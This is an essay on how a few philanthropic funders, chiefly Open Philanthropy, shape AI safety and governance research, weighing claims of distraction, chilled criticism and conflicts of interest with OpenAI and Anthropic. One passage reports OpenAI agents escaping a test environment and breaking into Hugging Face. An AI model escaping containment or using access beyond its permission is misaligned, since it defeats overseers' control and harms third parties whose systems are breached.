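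These are good objections to a claim about public discussion, but they are weaker against Gebru's claim about money. A grant pays particular people to do particular work, so we don't have to infer its existence from a change in public mood. One Open Philanthropy grant to RAND, for $5.5 million in April 2023, was larger than the $3.7 million that Gebru's institute started with.

Some funders of work on present harms blame technology companies, not philanthropists, for the focus on catastrophic risk. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, which announces a programme for nine journalists in 2026, accuses large technology companies of pushing "extinction narratives" and of capturing the media through grants. Each journalist can get up to $25,000, so direct support for all nine totals at most $225,000, about what Horizon pays two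 ordinary fellows in a year.

### The version on the American right

Since 2025, some of the loudest complaints about the same donors have come from people who want less regulation. In November 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and identifies Open Philanthropy as by far the largest.

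An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. That answers the accusation that it opposes technology, but barely addresses the concentration of funding. Weiss-Blatt is broadly right about that concentration, as the grants before 2023 show.

Sacks had less support for the claim that the money changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to measure the effect of one group of donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the risks the billionaires talk about.

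The campaign grew in 2026. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through political action committees, foundations, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Pirate Wires, a technology outlet hostile to effective altruism, reported that six grantmakers aligned with the movement had given $1.25 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving alone directed at least $1 billion that year across all its causes, so if it is one of the six, a large part of the total probably went to causes other than AI.

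These writers agree with Gebru that a few rich people have too much influence over how the public and the government see AI, but they disagree with her about almost everything else. She thinks the money helps companies avoid rules against present harms, while Sacks thinks it leads to rules that hold the companies back. The same funding could do both, by encouraging strict rules for future systems and distracting from rules for existing ones. But a general failure to regulate would fit Gebru's account and count against Sacks's, so evidence for one should not automatically count as evidence for the other.

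The right's version also does not fit easily with Horizon's nine Republican placements. Forlini describes the attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The attacks do not seem to have worked so far. A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

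### Does one worry crowd out another?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about present problems. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading differed in topic but not in style.

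Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. In the first and third experiments, people who read the headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause existential harm about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points.

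One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that a few would look significant by luck. The corrected P-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

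The third experiment repeated the question with 4,800 Americans and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, and the second experiment's fall of 0.42 lies well outside it. That fall was probably a fluke or a result of how that experiment asked the question. A small distraction effect remains possible.

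Respondents in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. That supports Adelstein against Sacks. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes summarized the findings more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

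The results are much weaker evidence about research agendas, because a participant can rate both killer machines and biased hiring software nine out of ten. But a Senate committee with room for six witnesses at a hearing cannot give six seats to each, and a doctoral student usually writes one thesis. The experiments also measured the effect of five short texts on strangers, whereas the critics are describing years of salaries, training and contacts for a few hundred specialists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the finding counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

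An institution can also be short of one resource and not another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator with no AI specialist on staff spends one hour a week on AI, all of it on bias. A Horizon fellow then joins the office and spends 30 hours a week on catastrophic risk and 10 on bias and privacy. If the fellow's briefings persuade the senator to spend 40 minutes of the weekly hour on catastrophic risk, near-term harms gain ten hours of expert staff work but lose 40 minutes of the senator's time. The critics' premise about limited attention is most plausible for people like the senator, whose hours no grant can increase.

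A grant can create a new research post, so new money for catastrophic risk displaces work on near-term harms only if the posts go to people who would otherwise have done that work, or if universities and other funders cut their own support in response. A survey of the public can't detect either effect, so the evidence would have to come from the researchers' careers.

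## The case that critics feared losing their funding

The fullest account of researchers who feared for their careers comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had added up Open Philanthropy's AI grants in a footnote to *Democratising Risk*. In 2021 Cremer worked at FHI, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that Jaan Tallinn co-founded. When they released the paper that December, they said senior scholars had tried to stop it because it might offend funders.

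A chilling effect doesn't require that Open Philanthropy ever punished anyone. A funder could sincerely welcome criticism and still get very little of it.

### What the paper argues

Cremer and Kemp were writing about existential risk research in general, which shares its main funder and many of its people with long-term AI governance. They argue that a set of ideas they call the "techno-utopian approach" has dominated this research since Nick Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s. The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable to explore new forms of life with much longer and richer experiences, such as modified humans or digital minds. Under total utilitarianism, we should maximise total well-being, no matter who has it or when they live. Under strong longtermism, we should, at least in some situations,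 choose whatever we expect to be best for the long-run future.

Together these beliefs make extinction look far worse than other disasters. Jason Matheny, who later became CSET's founding director, gave a low estimate of ten thousand trillion (10¹⁶) future people, even if nobody ever leaves Earth. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

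Cremer and Kemp object to what this approach counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach a very high level of technology. A billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe under this definition, like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

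Cremer and Kemp offer thin evidence that few people share these beliefs. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and include utilitarians. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey shows how much of the public would accept the ideas after hearing them explained. Cremer and Kemp admit this about transhumanism and say that an unusual view may be correct, but they think it is risky for a whole field to rely on one such view when so much is uncertain.

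The paper's discussion of halting technologies matters most for AI governance. According to the paper, writers in this tradition usually dismiss a halt as impossible or undesirable and prefer "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp think it is unclear why this would be easier than a ban. They also want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of the far future, to borrow methods from other kinds of risk assessment, and to give the public a say in policy.

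The paper says that Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, strongly echoed the techno-utopian approach in his essays. Critics of that approach were therefore attacking ideas close to those of a leader of the field's largest funder.

### Twenty-eight versions

Cremer and Kemp wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish the paper and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. They said that the published paper was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics.

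Some reviewers told the authors that the field was already diverse and that the techno-utopian approach either did not exist or did not dominate. According to the post, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders who shared the approach. Many of them were senior scholars, and they said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other people privately thanked the authors for "standing in the firing line" and asked not to be named.

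The post also says, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," a caveat that people who cite it often leave out. Cremer and Kemp thought that a field working under such a fear was "neither free nor fair" whether or not the fear was justified. In the discussion below the post, one of them wrote that the scholars had given no convincing reason to think Open Philanthropy would retaliate, and that this author's own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. The problem, in this author's view, was that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding believed it would retaliate and acted on that belief.

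The harm is harder to trace when researchers act out of fear of losing funding. If a professor talks a junior colleague out of a paper to protect a grant that Open Philanthropy would have renewed anyway, the colleague loses as much as if the funder had demanded it, but there is no record of it in the funder's files.

The account has weaknesses as evidence. Outsiders can't check what the scholars said or how hard they pushed, because Cremer and Kemp protected their privacy. "Tried to prevent" could mean anything from strong advice to a threat. Cremer and Kemp also had the impression, from a couple of dozen people, that reviewers reacted worse the more they identified with effective altruism. But those reviewers probably knew the criticised arguments best and noticed more of what the paper left out, which could explain their reaction.

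### What the funders said

People with influence over grants replied in public. William MacAskill, who had only skimmed the paper, said he was sorry the authors had been through this. He offered to fund, or find funding for, serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and gave an email address for suggestions. Nick Beckstead, who soon afterwards helped to run the FTX Future Fund, evidently wrote a reply promising that such criticism would not be "a black mark" in any funding decision he made. Jonas Vollmer, who ran a group of grantmaking funds called EA Funds, said it was interested in paying for critiques.

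Karnofsky probably gave the most direct reply. He was glad that Cremer and Kemp had published, thought some of their points were valid, and saw real harm in discouraging such work. He wrote that whoever had told them funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and asked them to make sure those people saw his message.

These promises have some value, because a funder that punished a critic after making them would look very bad. But they came after the paper was out, when objecting to it would have been embarrassing, and Beckstead could make promises only about his own decisions. They also couldn't help someone who had already abandoned a paper.

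Aaron Gertler, who had run the forum and was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, found it inconceivable that one paper would end FHI's funding, because FHI had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy money. CSER did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so he argued that it had no Open Philanthropy funding to lose.

His point about FHI is strong for the institute but less so for Cremer, since an institute can keep its grants while one of its researchers finds it harder to get the next job. His point about CSER is weaker because people at an institute with no grant may be especially careful while they hope for one. Gertler said he had no idea whether Open Philanthropy's lack of funding for CSER reflected a difference of ideas.

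Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, later said that effective altruists had been kind to her since publication and that people had become more aware of self-censorship. But some had told her that the paper would damage an institution, and others had suggested that her motives were malicious. She also said that she had met MacAskill and sent him ideas for reform, including ways to spread out funding decisions. By her account, he said he was busy and would pass them to his team, and she heard nothing more.

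The FTX Future Fund, a large funder in the same movement, did try something close to one of those ideas by giving other people money to hand out as grants. Cremer welcomed this, although she doubted that anyone was measuring how well it worked. The fund's adoption of a reform she favoured suggests that her criticism had not made her ideas unacceptable to funders in the movement.

### Was the paper just weak?

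Some readers thought the reviewers were reacting to a bad paper. Rubi J. Hudson, who then posted only as Rubi, called it poorly argued. Hudson said it tried to cover too much, often cited a paper or two where it needed an argument, and ignored obvious replies, such as the case for differential technological development and the difficulty of representing future generations in a democracy. Hudson agreed that a field is in a terrible state if people lose funding for criticizing the dominant view, but thought it perfectly valid for them to lose funding for poor criticism.

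Cremer and Kemp answered that criticising a whole approach required breadth, and that they were listing open questions rather than settling them. They had cited published work on many of these questions. They also complained that the field had adopted differential technological development with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it, while reviewers demanded a very high burden of proof from a paper in favour of democracy. That is a fair point about the field, but it doesn't strengthen their own arguments. Hudson said that the paper was well within acceptable limits and that no one should lose funding over it.

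The hostility also had a possible personal explanation. Kemp had begun an early draft with Émile Torres, who by then had a bad reputation among effective altruists, and Cremer joined in December 2020. She says the three parted because she and Kemp wanted a very different tone and content, and because Torres had already published large parts of the draft as a short book. She admits that Torres's reputation was one factor in the split. But it can't explain the later objections to publication if, as she says, the people who made them knew nothing about the earlier collaboration and none of their objections concerned Torres.

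Funders have to judge quality, and they can easily mistake disagreement for a low standard. One commenter gave the example of a funder that supports only researchers who think animals matter morally. If the funder keeps assessing whether each researcher fits, it may slowly start to require agreement with its own conclusions about what animals need. Another commenter pointed out that repeated rejection would be better evidence of poor work if there were many funders who didn't defer to each other. When one funder supplies most of the money, a critic who is turned down learns much less about the quality of their work.

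### The anonymous critics

Cremer took her case to a wider audience in Vox with *How effective altruists ignored risk* (January 2023). She wrote that by 2021 she and Kemp had concluded that much of the method in existential risk research "made no sense", and that they had hoped criticism would make room for other approaches. She said effective altruists funded, staffed and drove the field.

The same month, a group calling itself ConcernedEAs posted a very long critique, *Doing EA Better*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its members said they stayed anonymous because speaking openly would put their careers and future funding at risk. FTX had collapsed two months earlier, but they had written most of the post before that.

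An extract from the post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, argues that effective altruists welcome shallow criticism, such as the claim that a charity's rating should be 12 percent higher, but that deep critics, who say the movement's basic methods or leading figures are wrong, can expect hostility. The extract's best example comes from a contest that had invited criticism of the movement. One entry warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of career damage, and the entry won nothing. A related comment gave reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, and its author deleted it after heavy downvotes.

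The warning turned out to be right, so this is a good example of criticism that the movement needed and undervalued. It is weaker evidence that critics feared funders, because the contest's judges may have overlooked a good entry and the downvotes came from readers.

ConcernedEAs accepted that the funders' promises were sincere but thought it hard to rely on them. They saw few deep critics among grant recipients, and grantmakers with similar backgrounds and opinions. They also said they had seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers were not sufficiently "value-aligned", meaning close enough to the movement's outlook. This would be their most serious point if they had named a case, because it concerns how grantmakers behave rather than how outsiders feel. The extract also says that *Democratising Risk* caused significant conflict within CSER for much of 2021.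 If so, the trouble reached an institute that Open Philanthropy did not fund.

In *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky thanked the group and said it was unfortunate that they felt they had to be anonymous. He acknowledged that a funder has to judge people, but that judging them by what they say in public gives them a reason to keep quiet. His own rule was to count it against people if they misled others, including by being very confident and wrong, but not if they simply stated a view and gave their reasons.

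The rule is reasonable, but a critic who says that a whole field rests on a mistake could still worry about it. Such a critic will sound very confident, and a funder who believes in the field will probably think the critic is wrong. The funder could then sincerely turn the critic down for overconfidence, and the critic would experience the rejection as punishment for dissent.

Karnofsky's assurance did not satisfy ConcernedEAs, who wanted "costly signals", meaning steps that a funder would find hard to take unless it was serious. They proposed that funders hire known critics for a year to write long critiques, and that a separate foundation investigate the movement's institutions. One defence of the donors, *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, replied that the money belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna, so the movement can't simply vote on how to use it. It added that organisations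 could not easily band together to refuse the money, because that would ask tens or perhaps hundreds of people to risk their livelihoods. The argument about ownership seems right, but the reply also describes the dependence on donors that worried the critics.

### Telling fear from rejection

John Halstead, a researcher who thought effective altruism was unusually open to criticism, asked ConcernedEAs for examples. Apart from Cremer and Kemp, who had used their own names, which major critics had suffered serious consequences or had to hide? ConcernedEAs replied that a chilling effect stops people from publishing, "so of course there are few examples to point to". That reasoning is sound, but it makes the claim very hard to disprove, because examples would also be scarce if there were no chilling effect.

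*Speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, a forum post that urges people to publish despite their fears, sorts the possible outcomes by whether the critic published, whether the criticism was accurate, and whether the funder paid for the critic's work. Of the eight outcomes, outsiders can see only the four in which the critic published, and a chilling effect would show up mostly in the other four.

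We can't tell from the existence of published critics who kept their grants whether other researchers stayed silent out of fear. In a field with two such critics, eight more researchers might have dropped critical drafts because they were afraid, or nobody else might have had any criticism to make. The public record would be the same in both cases.

This limits what we can conclude from the critics who fared well. The philosopher David Thorstad, who writes the blog Ineffective Altruism, says in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* that effective altruists read his criticisms to the end and regularly invite him to speak, but also that he has been frightened at times. *Democratising Risk* became a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in September 2024. The publisher's page lists Cremer as a doctoral student at Oxford and Kemp as a fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced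 Study. So neither of them had to leave academic life, though they may still have faced lesser penalties.

Reports of fear are also hard to interpret. Sarah Levin noted on the forum that people sympathise with someone who fears professional retaliation and think less of someone who fears being looked at funny. Both will therefore tend to say they fear retaliation. Levin thought effective altruist institutions retaliate about as much as other professional workplaces. The cases Levin knew of had other causes, such as support for an institution that was out of favour, or ordinary power struggles.

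That is a good reason to discount what anonymous posters say about themselves. It applies less to the scholars in Cremer and Kemp's account, who were speaking privately and had no forum audience to win over. But they may have had another reason to bring up the funders, since it is easier to tell a colleague that a paper could cost the institute a grant than that it isn't good enough.

Gertler said he had spent a lot of time looking for a "smoking gun", a case in which someone had clearly lost support because of their criticism, and had never found one. He thought one would have turned up if things were as bad as people said. This is moderately good evidence against open retaliation, because people who lose a grant and leave the movement have little reason to stay quiet. It is hardly evidence about self-censorship, because funders have nothing to punish when people don't publish their criticism.

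Open Philanthropy could test for retaliation using its own files. Staff could take old proposals, remove the applicants' names and any sign of their past criticism, and ask new reviewers to score them. If the critics' scores rose much more than other applicants' scores, their reputations had probably counted against them. If the critics scored just as badly as before, weak proposals would be the simpler explanation. The test would work only for critics who had applied to do other work, because reviewers would recognize a proposal to write a deep critique even without a name on it.

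ConcernedEAs also suggested, for other reasons, giving out some of the money by lottery once grantmakers had removed the worst proposals. Researchers who knew their next grant depended on chance would have less to fear from the funder. If they published more criticism than similar researchers who still had to please a grantmaker, fear of losing funding would likely explain the difference.

Without a funding lottery, the best evidence would come from researchers who became less dependent on Open Philanthropy's money, either by getting tenure or by moving to a job it didn't fund. If many of them soon published criticisms, and dated drafts showed they had held those views for years, poor quality could not explain the delay, because no funder or journal had yet rejected the work.

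## The case that ties to OpenAI and Anthropic biased the research

Critics think Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic made the research it funded kinder to the two companies than it should have been. Its leaders and main donor had, between them, given money to OpenAI, invested in Anthropic and sat on both companies' boards, and Holden Karnofsky had married one of Anthropic's founders. Researchers might go easy on a company with such ties to their funder even if they weren't afraid of anyone.

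Some critics who allege bias mean that people at Open Philanthropy stood to make money if OpenAI and Anthropic did well. Others mean that the grantmakers were friends with people at the companies, saw AI much as they did, and funded work that reflected that outlook. A third possibility is that nobody's judgement suffered, but the ties look bad enough that outsiders have little reason to trust the research.

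If financial ties biased the research, grantees would likely have avoided the topics that could cost OpenAI or Anthropic most, such as copyright claims, antitrust cases, liability for harm or a halt to development. They would also likely have been less critical of those two companies than of Google or Meta. If friendships and a shared outlook biased it, grantees would likely have chosen much the same topics as the companies' own safety teams, such as tests for dangerous abilities, and treated OpenAI and Anthropic about as favorably as any other company whose safety team they respected. If the ties created only an appearance of bias, grantees would likely have chosen the same topics as similar researchers with other funders.

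### The ties and what became of them

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* listed most of the ties in October 2023. Some have since ended, and one has become much closer.

| Began | Tie | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company | Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business |
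| By March 2017 | Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president | They married, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board | Karnofsky left the board in 2021 |
| 2021 | Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic | Moskovitz and Tuna gave the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
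| By October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors | Muehlhauser stepped down in May 2024 |
| September 2023 | Jason Matheny, RAND's president, joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board | Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic but can elect and remove most of its directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the company filed before selling shares to the public. The filing also lists Daniela Amodei as chair of the board. The trust has kept adding members, most recently the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

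### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

Open Philanthropy deliberately used its OpenAI grant to buy a close relationship. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a company building it would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks.

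The same page discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two companies most worth getting close to, so at least two of the people it could ask about OpenAI worked there. It may have had other advisers, and OpenAI was a reasonable choice.

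Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, told Politico in 2023 that the grant was for AI safety and was not an investment. The grant did not buy shares, but "for AI safety" is a generous description, because the money was unrestricted and, by Open Philanthropy's own account, the recipient spent most of its effort advancing the state of the art.

Some critics go further and say that Open Philanthropy helped to create OpenAI. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had discussed the matter with Karnofsky thought that OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant, and would probably have raised money and set up its for-profit arm sooner. Another asked whether OpenAI might have run out of money before it had enough success to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. Nobody can settle this, but even the first participant's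 account isn't very comforting, since it implies that the grant only delayed OpenAI's turn to business.

### Who stood to gain

The public argument about money has mostly been about Moskovitz. In 2023 he promised that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved the stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The couple gave up their claim before most of the gain. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, put the company's value at $60 billion at the time of the transfer. It was worth $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises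 hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

The transfer may have left a less personal financial interest in place. If the nonprofit, which Levine declined to name, funds work on AI, the size of its grants will depend partly on Anthropic's share price. To take invented numbers, if it holds $5 billion in shares and gives away 5 percent of their value each year, it gives $250 million, and a law that cut the share price by a fifth would cost its grantees $50 million a year. Nobody at the nonprofit would personally lose money, but everyone who relied on its grants would have a reason to hope the law failed.

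TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* extends this worry to the whole field. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach, and one of them, Redwood Research, had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. TNW argues that the next large donors after Moskovitz and Tuna will get their wealth from shares in the companies that such groups examine, so a crash in AI shares would also cut the budget for examining those companies. This is still a forecast, and it does little to explain research that Open Philanthropy funded in 2020.

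Karnofsky had a much more direct interest than Moskovitz. He has acknowledged a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, and in 2023 he was still directing Open Philanthropy's AI strategy. After the share sale, CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) put her wealth at about $20 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would still leave the couple about $4 billion.

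Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, according to Levine, but directors have legal duties to a company whether or not they own shares in it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission and the people it affects along with its shareholders. Even so, the person who chose Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants owed a duty to one of the companies that AI governance researchers study. Disclosing that conflict doesn't remove it, and Muehlhauser did more to resolve it by leaving the board than any statement about shares could.

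### Licensing as a test

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who also complained about the focus on distant risks, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench the leaders, which included OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would put unique costs on companies that already had vast resources, and would give an advantage to start-ups building less dangerous systems, which would not have to comply.

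Both can be right, because licensing can help small companies that stay small while hurting those trying to catch up. Suppose that a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, and that the law requires one for any model that costs more than $100 million to train. A company spending $1 billion on a model pays an extra 2 percent. A start-up spending $10 million pays nothing, as Levine said. But a start-up that has raised $120 million to build its first model above the threshold has to spend a sixth of that on the licence, and it may have to wait for approval while the leaders, who already have theirs, carry on.

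Whether Open Philanthropy's ties influenced support for licensing is a separate question. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny, whose organisation Open Philanthropy funded, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose AI research had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2020, also recommended it.

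This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was not using grantees to promote its views. The clearest case is Matheny, who joined Anthropic's trust in the same year and publicly backed a policy that one of the company's founders had publicly rejected. It is weaker evidence on whether licensing would have benefited Anthropic, because a company can gain from a rule it opposes. Support for licensing fits better with OpenAI's position, but by then Karnofsky had been off OpenAI's board for two years and Open Philanthropy owned no stake in the company. Anyone who thinks advanced AI might kill people on a large scale also has an obvious reason to support licensing, whether or not they have ties to OpenAI.

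The critics have a better case in an email that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, sent in April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million. Alstott attached a detailed licensing proposal, said about 40 congressional staff members from both parties had seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. The recipients belonged to the Omidyar Network, which had helped pay for AI ethics research, so Alstott was willing to show the proposal to people outside Open Philanthropy's circle. RAND's spokesman said that the draft was not final and that RAND's rules stop funders from influencing its analysis. The email is evidence that a researcher at a grantee was privately promoting a policy to Congress, but it doesn't connect the policy to any company.

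California's SB 1047 is a harder test because both companies took a position on the bill. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, including a limit on the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted much of what it wanted, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a less demanding successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety rules like those Anthropic already had.

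The grantee in this case wanted more regulation than either company did. Anthropic did weaken the bill, but by writing to legislators under its own name.

Licensing and SB 1047 would both have let the companies keep building, whereas a halt would threaten their whole business. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone can't show that, because a grantmaker might also doubt that a pause is achievable or that protest is the way to get one. Elmore's accusation would be stronger if Coefficient had also refused to fund research on how a pause might work by people whose other research it funded.

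Moskovitz has since moved closer to Elmore's position than to Anthropic's. On the day of the share sale in November 2026, he told the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". It is hard to explain that statement as an attempt to protect an investment, although the nonprofit owned the investment by then.

### Friends with the same outlook

Friendships are harder to trace than funding, but they were common. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that nearly every safety researcher around San Francisco has close friends, colleagues or partners at the leading companies or in the same office. Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, founded the Alignment Research Center. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, started there and has hired people from Coefficient and other grantmakers in the movement. Christiano later ran safety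 work at the American government's AI standards centre and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The article says people generally handled these ties in good faith, but raises the concern that a few ideas could come to dominate such a close group.

The case's best example comes from technical research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of an AI system are doing internally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this work "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". This fits the shared-outlook claim, which predicts that outside researchers will work on what a company's own staff find interesting.

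But other factors also encouraged this work. Google DeepMind had researchers working on it too, though it recently pulled back from some of that work. University students wanted to study it, and some academics took it up because students needed supervisors. The grantmakers may have shared Anthropic's enthusiasm without causing it. Hendrycks's complaint also counts in Open Philanthropy's favour, since he runs an organisation that it had funded.

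In governance research, companies' own safety policies are the topic to watch for bias. Karnofsky, who led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics see motivated reasoning in that. Muehlhauser, who does not work for Anthropic, has also counted such company policies among the most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, along with chip export controls and a European code of practice.

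Muehlhauser has written that since 2010 his own reasoning has suggested that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though giving weight to other people's opinions makes him less sure. These are not the views of a corporate publicist, but he could still share Anthropic's outlook. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its rationale is roughly that a careful company should build AI even though AI may kill everyone. Grants to researchers who share this fear but reject Anthropic would be a better sign of independence.

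If a shared outlook explains the pattern, cutting the ties would change little. People who worried early about advanced AI founded both the grantmaking programme and Anthropic, and the grantmakers would probably have funded similar research even if Karnofsky had never met Daniela Amodei.

### Grantees who criticised the companies

Some forum readers doubted that people funded by Open Philanthropy often criticised AI companies, so Muehlhauser posted examples of staff and grantees who had done so. A colleague had collected the examples, and Muehlhauser called them a convenience sample, meaning they were the ones that were easy to find.

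A reader noticed that Muehlhauser's list of critical posts by grantees included Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect, which had never listed Open Philanthropy as a funder. Muehlhauser's colleague checked and found that Piper and another Future Perfect journalist, Sigal Samuel, had been included by mistake. Muehlhauser offered a similar critical post by Matt Reardon, a grantee, in their place. The reader also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, because the centre had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time over conflicts of interest. Neyman's inclusion was defensible, since Open Philanthropy had funded the centre in the past.

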